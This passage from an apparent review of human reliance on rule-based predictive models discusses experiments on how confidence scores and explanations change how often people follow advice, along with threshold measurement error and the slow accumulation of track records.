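People may also respond less to a rule's confidence score when the rule gives a reason. In the fact-checking experiment, people who got no explanation used high-scoring verdicts 21 points more often than low-scoring ones. The gap was 16 points for those who read an explanation of the verdict and 12 points for those who read one of the uncertainty. The differences between these gaps were not significant, but they are in the direction that Cau and colleagues' share-trading experiment would suggest. In that experiment, people shown a rule followed wrong advice about equally often at high and low confidence. Explanations also seemed to replace some checking. Without one, 83% of people opened every document, compared with 55% to 57% of those who got one.

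Showing people how a model reaches its suggestions doesn't always make them follow it more. In the bread-shop game, some participants saw a decision tree that showed, step by step, how the algorithm arrived at its suggestions. They followed 40% of the suggestions, compared with 45% for those who saw no explanation, although this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Those who also read about the algorithm's purpose followed only 36%, a significant difference. Altintas and colleagues think that people who could work out the suggestions themselves wrongly believed they could do better. They also cite a field experiment by DeStefano and colleagues at a retail company, where managers used a neural network's stock orders more than those from the simpler formula it replaced. People could therefore follow an annotated rule too little as well as too much, and a display that reduces trust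 would make them follow it even less.

Unlike most of these models, though, a rule shows exactly which facts it uses, so a doctor who knows something else about a patient can see that the rule doesn't include it. This should make it easier to decide when to overrule a doubtful prediction. The doctor still has to judge whether the additional fact matters, and it may overlap with one of the conditions. For example, grey hair adds little to a rule that already uses age.

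Rules are also more sensitive than many models to small errors in measurement. Suppose a rule classifies patients as high risk if their blood pressure is over 140, and a patient has a reading of 142. If the measurement error has a standard deviation of 5, and all true values near the reading are equally plausible beforehand, there is a 34% chance that the patient's true blood pressure is 140 or lower. The rule's usual annotation is the same for this patient as for one with a reading of 180. Wang, Zhang and Lim's results suggest that reducing the uncertain reading's influence on the prediction might work better than printing a warning next to it, but they tested explanations in which inputs contribute gradually instead of through sharp thresholds.

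A track record is easy to keep for a rule but may take a long time to become useful. Ten results can't reliably distinguish a rule that is right in 80% of cases from one that is right in 65%, because the first has a 32% chance of making at least three errors and the second has a 26% chance of making no more than two. If a hospital sees 500 patients a year and a rule covers 1% of them, collecting even ten results takes two years. Narrow rules therefore take the longest to check, although they need it most because their training precision is often inflated.
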